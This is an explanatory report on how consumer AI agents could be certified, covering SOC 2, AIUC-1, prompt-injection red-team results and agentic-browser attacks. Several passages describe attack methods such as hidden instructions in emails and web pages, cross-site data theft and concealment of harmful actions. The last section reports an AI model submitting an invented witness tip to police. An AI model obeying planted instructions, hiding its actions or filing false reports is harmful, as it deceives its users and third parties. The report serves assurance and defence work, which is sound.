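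In May 2026 the AICPA told its peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, to look harder at SOC 2. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that reading a single engagement file often isn't enough to show that a firm is reusing a template. If reviewers see unreasonable timelines or other warning signs, they may compare several engagements, often about five, for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures. An engagement that wasn't tailored to the client's risks counts as "nonconforming", and the firm may have to let an outsider review its completed work. From June, AICPA staff also planned to contact the leaders of these reviews early on. Also in June, Kelly (2026), writing in *Boardroom*, a column in the Institute of Internal Auditors' magazine, urged company boards to question cheap "SOC audit mills".

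### The AICPA's revision for AI

On 28 October 2026 the AICPA published a draft revision of the Trust Services Criteria, which date from 2017, and is taking comments until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to engagements that begin on or after 31 December 2027, though auditors and their clients may adopt them earlier. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) lists the AI subjects the draft adds, including prompt manipulation, monitoring of models, data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from) and the risks of automated decisions.

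Several proposed changes would matter for the household agent. The draft has three criteria on change management instead of one. Its criterion on vendors would prompt auditors to ask how the company evaluates outside components, including AI models and plugins, which might bring third-party skills into the audit. The draft also mentions prompt injection under access controls.

But the AI material comes as "points of focus", which an auditor may consider when judging whether a company meets a criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company doesn't have to address each one. Fitzgerald adds that guidance on applying the criteria to AI is still being developed. So a vendor with weak defences against prompt injection could receive a clean opinion under the new criteria, though the auditor would probably ask more questions about those defences.

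A vendor that starts a twelve-month observation period when the new criteria take effect will not have a report until about the beginning of 2029, which is slow for products that change every few weeks. Meanwhile, the AICPA has joined with AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, to offer a separate certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

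### What a consumer scheme should borrow

The most useful feature of a Type 2 report is that it provides evidence over a period. A vendor can prepare for a one-day inspection much more easily than it can appear compliant across six months of release records. A consumer certifier could ask for the same records and check that each new model passed through the promised tests before it reached families.

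SOC 2 requires a written scope but gives the vendor too much freedom in setting it. A consumer scheme should set a minimum scope that includes privacy, the agent's handling of mail and payments, and any skills marketplace the vendor runs. The scope statement should be public and short enough for users to read before they install the agent.

Exceptions should be public too. The AICPA restricts SOC 2 reports partly because outsiders may misread them, and a full list of controls could help an attacker. A certifier could still publish a sentence such as "two of 25 sampled updates went out before testing was complete". A family would learn more from that than from a badge that looks the same for every company.

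Finally, a named professional should sign each report. American accountants who sign SOC 2 reports must be licensed, follow rules on independence and competence, and answer to state boards. The Delve allegations suggest that a signature gives little assurance when nobody checks the work behind it, so the scheme would need its own peer reviewers. They could start by comparing five reports from the same auditor, as the AICPA's reviewers do.

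## Standards written for AI agents

A vendor can pass a SOC 2 audit without anyone testing how its agent responds to a hostile email. AIUC-1, a standard that the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched in 2025, is meant to address this. An auditor checks the vendor's controls, much as in SOC 2, but testers also attack the agent and record what it does. Vendors can already get certified, so AIUC-1 is the closest existing standard to the mark our family would need, although AIUC wrote it for companies that buy software.

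### What AIUC-1 requires

The revision for the third quarter of 2026 has 51 requirements and 130 controls. Each requirement sets out something the vendor must do, and its controls list the measures an auditor looks for. The requirements fall into six domains, which Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, describes for the audit firm Schellman:

- Data and privacy covers the vendor's data policies, access to customers' data, leaks and unauthorised training.
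- Security covers attacks such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that talk a model out of its rules.
- Safety covers harmful outputs, with outside testing and human review of flagged cases.
- Reliability covers hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact) and unauthorised tool calls.
- Accountability covers who approves and owns the system, plans for failures, and checks on suppliers.
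- Society covers misuse of the agent for cyberattacks or against national security.

Our family would care most about security and reliability, because a planted email or an unwanted purchase would fall under them. Accountability overlaps heavily with what SOC 2 auditors already examine.

AIUC-1's data requirements are more specific than SOC 2's. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes one that requires vendors to let an agent access only information relevant to the task, based on the user's role and the context. Others are meant to stop one customer's data from reaching another customer, and personal data from leaking through outputs or logs. The January 2026 version published by LatticeFlow also requires vendors to tell customers how their data is used for training and how long it is kept. A family could use that information if the vendor wrote it in plain language.

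Some AIUC-1 requirements need much less evidence than others. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy requirements in the safety and society domains, where conformity is a matter of judgement. He advises buyers to check what testing was done in those domains.

### How a vendor gets certified

According to Sigman, certification usually takes four to eight weeks. The vendor first decides which agent to put forward. AIUC's staff then collect policies, technical documents and test procedures, list what is missing, and help the vendor fill the gaps. Next, AIUC tests the agent with hostile inputs and checks for hallucinations, data leaks, unsafe tool calls and harmful outputs. Finally, an auditor judges all the evidence against the standard.

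AIUC might find in the first week that nothing screens the household agent's incoming mail for hidden instructions. The vendor would add a filter with AIUC's advice, and AIUC would then try to get past it. This could well make the agent safer, but AIUC would be testing a defence it had helped design. AIUC also wrote the standard and sells insurance for certified agents.

The vendor picks its auditor from firms that AIUC has accredited. Schellman was the first, and Sensiba, an American accounting firm, announced its full accreditation on 4 November (Sensiba, 2026). Sensiba says that in its AIUC-1 work the auditor reviews the production code, configuration and logs. These are stronger evidence than a policy document because they can show whether a promised filter is running in the product customers use.

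The certificate lasts 12 months. To keep it, a vendor must undergo new tests at least every three months and a full audit each year. The quarterly tests are far more frequent than most company audits, but a vendor that updates its agent every two weeks would still release about six versions between tests. Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask separately for the latest quarterly results.

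AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so it can respond to new attacks much faster than the AICPA can. The frequent revisions also mean that two agents with the same mark may have met different requirements, so each certificate needs to show which revision the agent met.

The amount of testing varies between products. KPMG (2026) reported more than 900 technical tests of its aIQ Capture platform. According to Moras, in *Cursor earns AIUC-1 certification for agent security and reliability*, the maker of Cursor, a tool that writes software, reported several thousand scenarios in two rounds. Neither total is very informative without the number of failures and a description of how hard the tests were, because a thousand variations on one crude attack might reveal less than twenty good attacks.

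### Three requirements, and the evidence for each

Requirement B001 concerns adversarial robustness, meaning how well the agent withstands deliberate attacks. aiuc1.pages.dev's *Security*, an unofficial guide, summarises it as "Quarterly red-teaming against prompt injection, jailbreaking and data poisoning." Red-teaming requires the outside testers to behave like attackers, not just read the vendor's security policy, and they must do this every quarter.

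Of the three attacks, prompt injection matters most to a household. A tester might give the agent what looks like a school newsletter, with a hidden instruction to forward a bank statement. Jailbreaking usually comes from the user, and few families will try to trick their own agent, though a teenager might. Data poisoning happens while a model is being trained, so testers who see only the finished agent would have trouble finding it.

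The evidence for B001 is a report from the testers. Two related requirements cover defences that run all the time. B002 requires the vendor to monitor for signs of injection and update its detection rules quarterly, and B005 requires it to filter inputs as they arrive.

CompliancePoint's list requires the vendor to implement an adversarial testing programme. A vendor can do this faithfully and still find that many attacks succeed. None of these descriptions gives a maximum attack success rate, the number a family would most want. AIUC must apply some standard when it decides who passes, and KPMG's announcement hints at what it might be. A KPMG representative told CFO Dive that the tests had found no critical or major vulnerabilities. They may still have found minor ones, and whether one leaked bank statement counts as minor depends on how the severity scale's writers define the term.

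Requirement D003 is meant to prevent agents from making unsafe or unauthorised tool calls, according to Aguardic, which sells software to help vendors comply. Aguardic's product checks each call against a list of permitted tools and limits on the call's details. For example, the household agent's payment tool might allow only payments of up to $50 to shops the family has used before. An auditor could find that limit in the configuration, try a $60 purchase and check the log to see whether the harness blocked it.

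This is one of the more useful requirements for a household, because the limit holds even if a planted email has fooled the model. But someone has to decide what "unauthorised" means. A company administrator can write down what each employee's agent may do, but a parent may just say "sort out the camping trip", leaving the agent to work out whether that includes paying a non-refundable deposit.

A companion requirement, D004, makes the vendor test whether such limits work. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* reproduces its wording as of April 2026. The vendor must appoint outside experts to evaluate tool calls at least every three months. They look for calls that carry out unauthorised actions, reach restricted information or make decisions "beyond their intended scope". D004 is mandatory, and the typical evidence is an evaluation report with:

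- the list of risks the experts tested
- their methods and findings
- a record of the repairs, with deadlines

The vendor should also keep records of the assessors' qualifications and independence. Like B001, D004 specifies no maximum failure rate. Suppose the assessors found that the household agent overspent in three of 200 shopping tasks. The vendor could apparently still satisfy D004 if the report described the fault and tracked the repair. AIUC's own tests might be stricter, but a buyer could not tell that from the requirement.

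"Intended scope" is also easier to define for a company's agent. An agent that answers questions about invoices should not change salaries. A household agent is sold as able to do almost anything for its owner, so very little is clearly outside its scope.

In July 2026 AIUC added two requirements for coding agents to its standard. Moras writes that the standard now covers these agents' protection of secrets (passwords and access keys), generation of secure code, identities and permissions, and the security of MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools). Protecting secrets is the most relevant of these to a family. Programmers often leave secrets in the files that a coding agent reads.

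To pass, an agent has to keep secrets when testers try to extract them. The evidence for Cursor combined Schellman's audit of documented controls with adversarial tests of the product, which also covered unsafe commands and data deletion.

A family's inbox also holds secrets, such as password-reset links and one-time login codes. An agent that pastes a login code into a stranger's web form does much the same damage as one that publishes a programmer's access key. With fairly modest changes, mainly new test cases, AIUC could extend its work on secrets to agents that read email.

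### Choosing which agent to certify

Zeltser's main criticism of AIUC-1's scope is that the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor therefore decides what counts as an agent, which one to submit, and which tools, data flows and settings to include. The maker of our household agent could submit the version that drafts replies to email and leave out the one that shops.

KPMG's press release describes the firm as the first Big Four accounting firm to achieve AIUC-1 certification, but the certificate covers only one platform, aIQ Capture, which the release names. A consumer who saw only a badge next to a company's name would probably assume it covered everything the company sold.

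Sigman advises starting with the agents that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. A vendor that followed this advice would submit the shopping agent first. The advice is not binding, though, and a vendor in a hurry has a reason to start with an agent it expects to pass.

AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, written for the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, argues that assurance should be specific to a deployment and state the boundary of the system. Cursor's report partly follows this approach, since Moras says it includes the scope of the certification and detailed test results.

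A stated boundary answers part of the criticism, because it lets a careful buyer see what the vendor left out, but the vendor can still leave it out. A minimum scope would help more, and a consumer version of SOC 2 would need one too. A definition of "agent" would not help much, because a vendor with five agents that all met the definition could still submit only the safest.

### The joint certification with the accountants

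On 19 October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Bramwell reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents.

The SOC 2 part would cover the vendor's staff and release records, and the AIUC-1 part would report the results of test attacks on the agent, which AIUC normally performs itself. Sensiba could examine both the company's records and the agent's controls because it is an accounting firm and an accredited AIUC-1 auditor.

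The AICPA's involvement could also bring in the accountants' peer reviewers, though it isn't clear how closely they would examine AIUC's share of the work. Judging the quality of 900 attacks takes different expertise from spotting a copied risk assessment. If the SOC 2 part keeps its usual restrictions on who can read it, a family would learn that the vendor had passed but couldn't read the reasons.

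### Other efforts under way

AIUC-1 is the only current effort that offers vendors a certificate based on attacks on a particular agent. Several public and non-profit bodies are working on related problems.

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. The same month, NIST published a concept paper on how companies might identify agents and control what they may do, using existing login standards such as OAuth. This could eventually help households too, because a connector often gives an agent access to the whole mailbox when it only needs to read this week's messages from the school. But the initiative does not yet provide a standard that a vendor could be certified against.

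The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, launched STAR for AI in October 2025. At its first level, a company answers a questionnaire about its own AI controls. A higher level requires certification to ISO/IEC 42001, the management-system standard, so it mainly covers the company. The Cloud Security Alliance has also added AIUC-1 certifications to its public STAR Registry. This is useful because a family could at least check there that a badge was real.

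The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, set up a focus group in July 2026. ITU focus groups prepare material that permanent study groups may later develop into standards. Focus groups can't approve standards themselves, so any standard a laboratory could test against is probably years away.

Consumer Reports starts from a different question in its work with Stanford on "loyal" agents, which is whether an agent acts in its user's interests or in those of the vendor, a shop or an advertiser. For example, the household agent might replace a broken kettle with a $70 model because the shop pays the vendor a commission, although a $40 one would have done. The agent could still pass every test described above, because nobody attacked it, the payment was within its limit, and everything it said about the kettle was true.

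Sigman's list of what AIUC-1 assesses doesn't include conflicts of interest such as commissions. A company that buys software can deal with commissions in its contract or ask its purchasing department to compare prices, but a family would probably never notice them. The problem has already appeared in add-ons. Unit 42 found a financial-advice skill on ClawHub whose links paid its publisher.

| Effort | Status | What it covers | Can a vendor certify an agent under it today? |
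|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | In use since 2025, with quarterly revisions | One chosen agent and the controls around it | Yes |
| AICPA and AIUC | Announced in October 2026 | SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together | Yes, as a joint offering |
| NIST's initiative | Launched in February 2026 | Security, identity and common protocols | No |
| STAR for AI | Open since October 2025 | The company's AI controls | No, but the registry lists AIUC-1 certificates |
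| ITU focus group | Set up in July 2026 | Preparation for possible standards | No |
| Consumer Reports' "loyal" agents | Research and workshops | Whether an agent serves its user | No |

### From a company's agent to a family's

The people who shaped AIUC-1 were mostly thinking of large companies. Moras says that more than 100 security and risk leaders from Fortune 500 companies gave input, and that MITRE (a non-profit research organisation), the Cloud Security Alliance and Stanford researchers contributed technical work. Sigman recommends the standard to regulated businesses, suppliers under pressure from corporate buyers, compliance teams and makers of AI products. The certified products match this audience, and none is an agent for a family's mail and shopping. They include Cursor and Lovable, which write software, and KPMG's platform. CPA Practice Advisor (2026) also reports certificates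 for Fieldguide's auditing agents in May and BlackLine's financial-operations platform in November.

A household certifier could still reuse much of the technical content, including many of the attack methods. A hidden instruction in an invoice works in much the same way whether the invoice goes to an accounts department or to a parent. Requirements for limits on tool calls, separation between customers' data and filters on incoming text would protect both.

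The settings used in testing are a bigger obstacle. Cursor's testers used what Moras calls a "representative enterprise configuration". They tested rules and hooks, which let an organisation shape the agent's behaviour and check its actions, and Auto-review, which evaluates risky commands before they run. This is a fair test of the product that large customers use, but people who install an agent at home usually keep the default settings, except for the ones that get in the way. If a family turns off a confirmation step, a test with that step switched on is a poor measure of their risk. A household certificate should rest on tests with the default settings, and then with the weakest settings the vendor lets an ordinary user choose.

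Some of the requirements also depend on workplace arrangements that families don't have. Limiting data access by "user role" makes sense where the sales staff and the payroll staff have separate accounts. In a household, two adults may share a mailbox, and a child may use the same tablet. The agent would need to let a 12-year-old ask about football practice but not read a parent's medical results or order a games console. Testing this would require cases written with families in mind.

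A related problem is that the customer AIUC-1 protects is usually a business that can read a report and negotiate. Zeltser suggests four checks for such a buyer: finding out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered; reviewing the testing in the safety and society domains; seeing whether the vendor also holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate; and asking for the latest quarterly results. A family could do the ISO check, since those certificates are public. The others require the report, the knowledge to interpret it, or a vendor willing to answer questions from a customer paying $20 a month.

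A consumer certifier would have to do these checks for the family and publish the results. It could accept an AIUC-1 report as part of the evidence, particularly for the code and configuration review, which would be expensive to repeat. But it would need its own tests of payments, shared accounts, add-ons and conflicts of interest, with a maximum failure rate for each.

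## Prompt injection: what can be tested before release

A certifier that wants to set a maximum failure rate for prompt injection needs a way to measure that rate. Developers and outside testers now publish such measurements, and the best results have improved sharply. But the results depend heavily on test conditions. For example, a single document lists attack success rates of 0%, 0.2%, 2.0% and 3.7% for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026.

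### How a planted sentence competes with the user's request

Suppose a parent asks the household agent to summarise the morning's email. The harness combines the vendor's standing instructions, the parent's request and the emails into one long text for the model. One email, apparently from a delivery company, contains an instruction to forward a bank statement, written in white type on a white background. The parent can't see the instruction, but the model receives it with the rest of the text.

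Conventional software keeps commands separate from data, so a mail program can display the word "delete" without deleting anything. A language model processes the developer's instructions and outside data as the same stream of tokens, the fragments of words that models work with (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The harness can label the email and tell the model not to obey anything inside the labels, and developers train models to respect such labels. But the labels are also text, so they make the model less likely to obey the planted sentence but don't rule it out.

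The attacker doesn't need to know the family. In its system card for Opus 5, a report on its tests of the new model, Anthropic points out that one text planted on a public web page can compromise any agent that reads the page. A browser gives attackers more places to plant such text, including advertisements and embedded documents.

### What a static audit can and can't find

An auditor could read every file in the household agent and find nothing to repair, because the harness is supposed to pass emails to the model, which is supposed to follow instructions. The weakness comes from the model's response to a particular combination of words, and no line of code specifies that response.

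Faults in the software around the model are different because a code review can find them and the maker can patch them. Cross describes two that Microsoft disclosed in May 2026 in Semantic Kernel, its framework for building agents. Injected text could make the framework run unauthorised code because of the way it connected the model's output to tools.

A static audit can also establish whether an agent reads text from strangers, has access to private data, and can send something out. If it does all three, a sentence planted in a stranger's text can make it send out the family's documents. An agent that reads strangers' mail but can't send anything might write a misleading summary, but it can't leak a bank statement. An auditor can usually work this out from the list of tools and permissions, without running the agent. Outgoing channels are easy to overlook. For example, an agent that can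 open web addresses has one, because an address can carry data to the site's owner.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, had all three in 2025. Cross reports that researchers found a flaw called EchoLeak, in which Copilot processed an email with hidden text and leaked confidential data without the user having to click on anything.

The household agent's email connector alone provides all three, because strangers can write to the inbox, the inbox holds private messages, and the agent can reply. The audit would therefore flag almost any agent that a family would want to buy. It could still show that a version with read-only mail and no browser is safer, but testers would have to attack the full version to measure how often attacks succeed.

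### A competition with 271,588 attempts

The security-testing company Gray Swan ran a public competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked 13 models over three weeks for a share of $40,000. The researchers call attacks through planted text "indirect" prompt injection.

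The organisers built 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used tools for jobs such as shopping, finance and home automation; in 15, it wrote software; and in eight, it operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard. Each scenario had a harmless task, one place where the attacker could insert text, and a harmful action the attacker tried to cause. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to check for urgent emails, and the attacker controls the body of a marketing message. The attacker succeeds if the agent marks an email about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary.

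In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent both carried out the harmful action and hid it. A program checked the action, and an automated judge scored the agent's final reply for any sign of the attack. In seven scenarios only the action counted, and in two only the reply. Testing for concealment makes sense for household use because few parents will read a log of tool calls if the agent's summary looks sensible.

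Of the 271,588 attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates exclude four scenarios from a trial round. Attempts against agents that used tools, the closest match for our household agent, succeeded 4.82% of the time, compared with 2.51% for coding agents.

The headline rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because they also require concealment. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly 53% of those cases its reply also met the judge's criteria, which gives the 8.5% headline rate. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried it out in between 1% and 3% of attempts. A certifier should publish both rates, because forwarding a bank statement is harmful even if the agent openly says it did so.

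Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, which suggests that attackers were not running out of ideas and had not suddenly found a method that worked on everything. Successes rose faster in some stretches, possibly because participants found a good method and reused it. Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the competition, faced about 12,000 attempts. Its 0.5% attack success rate amounts to around 60 successes, and attackers got through in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted, so a patient attacker could still expect to beat it.

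These participants knew much more than real attackers usually do. They could read the whole conversation before writing the attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause. Someone emailing a family at random would have to guess what the parent had asked and which tools the agent had. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, and warn against reading them as measures of security in real use. Real harm could still exceed these rates, because they didn't study attackers who adapt over several turns and the concealment condition excludes harm that the agent disclosed.

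After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but none that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A laboratory that used only weak attacks would therefore pass almost any good model. To learn much, it would need attacks that had beaten the strongest models available.

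Models with similar general ability can differ in how well they resist attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, by CAISI, the American institute that took part, suggests that such comparisons could help people judge the risks of models they might adopt. Families can't get this information from the rankings that usually make the news, which measure general ability.

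### Newer models, and a result of zero

The models in the competition are now old. Anthropic tested Opus 5 against attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 simulated browser settings, with ten attempts in each. None of the 1,290 attempts succeeded when the model ran with auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. One part of auto mode inspects incoming material for planted instructions, and another blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

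Without these safeguards, 3.70% of attempts succeeded, in 11 of the 129 settings. Under the same conditions, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the previous model, Opus 4.8, in 81 settings. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents the new result as a possible breakthrough but notes that the zero success rate depends on auto mode.

Anthropic's browser test used Claude Cowork and compared the bare model with the model in auto mode. Anthropic gives no browser result for Cowork with auto mode off, a setting in which it still inspects incoming material. A certifier would need to test that setting because some families will use it.

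Anthropic also used a newer Gray Swan test with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that the testers chose because the attacks worked on many models. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. Among models not made by Anthropic, Muse Spark had the best result within 15 attempts, at 16.5%.

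This makes Opus 5 look far more robust than its rivals, and the comparison may understate the difference, because Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. But Gray Swan's attacks were a fixed set, and Anthropic warns that a model can do well against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. Dziemian and colleagues give a similar warning, citing work in which attackers who adapted their methods got past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%.

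OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.6 with its GPT-6 models. The September *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the October card for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both have a section on prompt injection. Cross reports that Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and Luna 95.80%, so 2.87% and 4.20% would have succeeded. Cross took these figures from a blog's analysis of the card and doesn't state how many attempts the attacker had or which safeguards were running.

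Anthropic has also released newer models since Opus 5. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the November card for the newest ones, which again covers prompt injection. A certifier can't apply Opus 5's results to them. In the browser test without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 but only 0.93% against the smaller, less powerful Claude Sonnet 5, so a vendor that upgrades its agent's model could make the agent less safe.

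### Why these figures don't make a league table

An attacker with 200 attempts should do better than one with a single attempt. VentureBeat cites Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a screen without safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one breach rose to 78.6%. In a restricted coding setting, no attack on the same model succeeded in 200 attempts.

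The results below are all attack success rates, and no two rows describe the same test under the same conditions:

| Model and test | Attempts | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, public competition | About 12,000 in total | None added | 0.5% of attempts, with concealment |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Up to 200 | None | 78.6% chance of a breach |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | Up to 200 | On | 57.1% chance of a breach |
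| Claude Opus 5, browser | 10 per setting | None | 3.70% of attempts, 11 of 129 settings |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 10 per setting | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 200 per scenario | None | 0.56% of attempts, 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's newer test | Up to 15 | None | 2.0% chance of a success |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's newer test | Up to 15 | Those in the public service, if any | 20.0% chance of a success |
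| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's test | Not stated by Cross | Not stated by Cross | 2.87% |

Opus 5's 2.0% is the rate when the attacker gets 15 attempts, while Cross's 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol may allow only one, so the figures do not show that GPT-6 Sol is nearly as robust as Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1%, for one attempt on Gray Swan's test, was measured with different attacks from GPT-6 Sol's 2.87%, so the table does not show that OpenAI improved its models between the two.

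Whether results are counted by attack or by scenario can change the impression they give as much as the number of attempts does. Only 0.56% of coding attacks on Opus 5 succeeded, but attackers broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once. The success rate per attack is relevant to an attacker who sends one email to a million strangers, while the share of scenarios broken is closer to the risk from someone who can keep trying with the same family, such as an angry former partner.

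A vendor could choose whichever row makes its product look best. To prevent this, the certifier would have to fix the number of attempts, the settings and the attack set in advance, then run every vendor's agent through the same test. It should also replace the attacks regularly, as CAISI recommends, because developers can train against a set they have seen.

### When the agent can see other websites

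Attack success rates measure how often an attack takes control of the agent. The damage an attack can do depends on what the agent can reach, which a certifier can measure separately. Browsers have long enforced the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading or changing content that belongs to another. If a family has its bank open in one tab and a recipe site in another, the recipe site can't read the account balance. An agent that can read both tabs might pass the balance to the recipe site.

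In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (2026), Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents. They ran the tests in January and February 2026, using their own pages on separate domains. They carried out a complete attack on ChatGPT Atlas in Agent Mode, stealing test data. They found that Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the conditions for such an attack, provided a prompt injection succeeded. Some agents could also read passwords that the page displays as dots.

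The experiments didn't measure how often an attack would work. For three of the four browsers, the researchers showed only that a successful injection would have a path to data on another site. The full attack also requires the other site to allow certain kinds of embedding, which limits the number of exposed pages. The finding is still serious because, in these browsers, a barrier that used to be a firm rule now depends on how well the model resists planted text.

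OpenAI declined the researchers' report because, in its view, the report lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection. Anthropic had not replied by mid-April. Roesner and Kohlbrenner said Google, Microsoft and Brave sent thoughtful responses. The two advised users to be careful with all such browsers and found stronger security in Brave, Edge and Firefox, whose agents could do less at the time. "Browser agents aren't ready for the public," Kohlbrenner said, as quoted in Live Science's *AI web browsers 'aren't ready for the public,' scientists warn*. The vendors may have changed their designs since then.

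Most published attack tests miss this problem because they test one page at a time. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026) describes a benchmark meant to fill this gap, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the planted text to try to make the agent move data from one website to another. A test for the household agent should include cases like these, with a bank or medical site open next to an ordinary one. The certifier can also repeat the Washington experiments cheaply, since checking what an agent can see on a test page doesn't require skilled attackers.

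### Low enough to insure, or a matter of design?

Some people would treat prompt injection as an ordinary insurable risk. Banks and insurers cover card fraud even though it still happens, but they need to know roughly how often it happens and what it costs. If a family receives five planted messages a year that fit its agent, each succeeds 0.2% of the time, and a success costs $2,000 on average, the expected loss is 5 × 0.002 × $2,000, or $20 a year, which is about the price of a month's subscription. The 0.2% is Opus 5's rate for one attempt on Gray Swan's test, but the five messages and the $2,000 are invented.

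The main difficulty with this argument is that it depends on how many attacks families receive and what each one costs. System cards report neither number, only how often test attacks succeed. An insurer could learn both from claims, as with card fraud, if families noticed the losses, but the attacks in the competition were designed to go unnoticed.

Many losses could also occur at once, because the same planted text could reach every agent that reads a popular web page. Cross describes a worse case from OpenAI's simulated tests, in which some planted texts made an agent pursue the attacker's goal and copy the text into its own email replies, where other agents might read it. Insurers can cover correlated losses, as they do with floods, but they charge more and limit the cover. Compensation also can't make a leaked medical letter private again.

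The opposing view is that attackers can always try new wording, so only a design that separates instructions from data can provide assurance. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Dziemian and colleagues found attacks that worked across many models, and conclude from them that agents need defences in the surrounding system as well as better training. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits, which demonstrated its own attacks on such browsers, recommends extending the same-origin policy to the agent itself. Like a spending limit in the harness, this rule doesn't rely on the model to spot the attack.

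Separation makes the agent less useful, however. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that the most restrictive browsers gave the agent only limited information about a page, which severely reduced what it could do. Some household tasks also require the agent to act on what a stranger wrote. If a parent says "pay the plumber's invoice", the agent has to get the amount and account number from the plumber's email, and it could just as easily take them from a forged invoice. Separating websites also would not have stopped the agent in the competition from marking the deadline email as read, since an agent that manages an inbox must be able to do that.

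The choice is less stark in practice, because the best result so far came from combining a more robust model with safeguards around it. But both parts of auto mode are detectors, which can miss an attack, and testing them on 129 settings gives a measured rate, not a guarantee. For bank transfers, passwords and mail to new recipients, where one successful attack can do irreversible harm, a certificate should also require a limit that doesn't depend on recognising the attack. A measured rate may be enough where mistakes do little harm, such as misfiling a newsletter.

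## Tool misuse: harmful actions with no attacker

An agent can also harm its owner when nobody is attacking it. For example, an owner might ask it to make room in a full mailbox, and it might delete the only copy of a tenancy agreement. The login is valid, the command is allowed, and the mail service carries it out correctly, so a certifier can't find this kind of tool misuse by looking for an intruder or a forbidden command.

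### An invented witness

Late on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four kinds of unintended action the company found.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Haiku was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages" when it landed on a page about the murder that had a tip form. Its instructions banned logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Haiku wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the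 police to get in touch if this was relevant. According to the consultant Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*, the page contained no description of anyone. Haiku also left the name and contact fields blank, as the form allowed, so the police could not have contacted it.

The police said the tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The company says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact. In this case that was partly luck, because Anthropic's precautions didn't stop the tip.

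Anthropic's explanation emphasises the gap in the instructions, and the gap was real. A false murder tip arguably counts as "destructive", but a text box and a button don't look destructive. Still, a person given the same rules would hardly have needed another one against posing as a witness, so the missing rule only partly explains why the model filled in the form with a lie.

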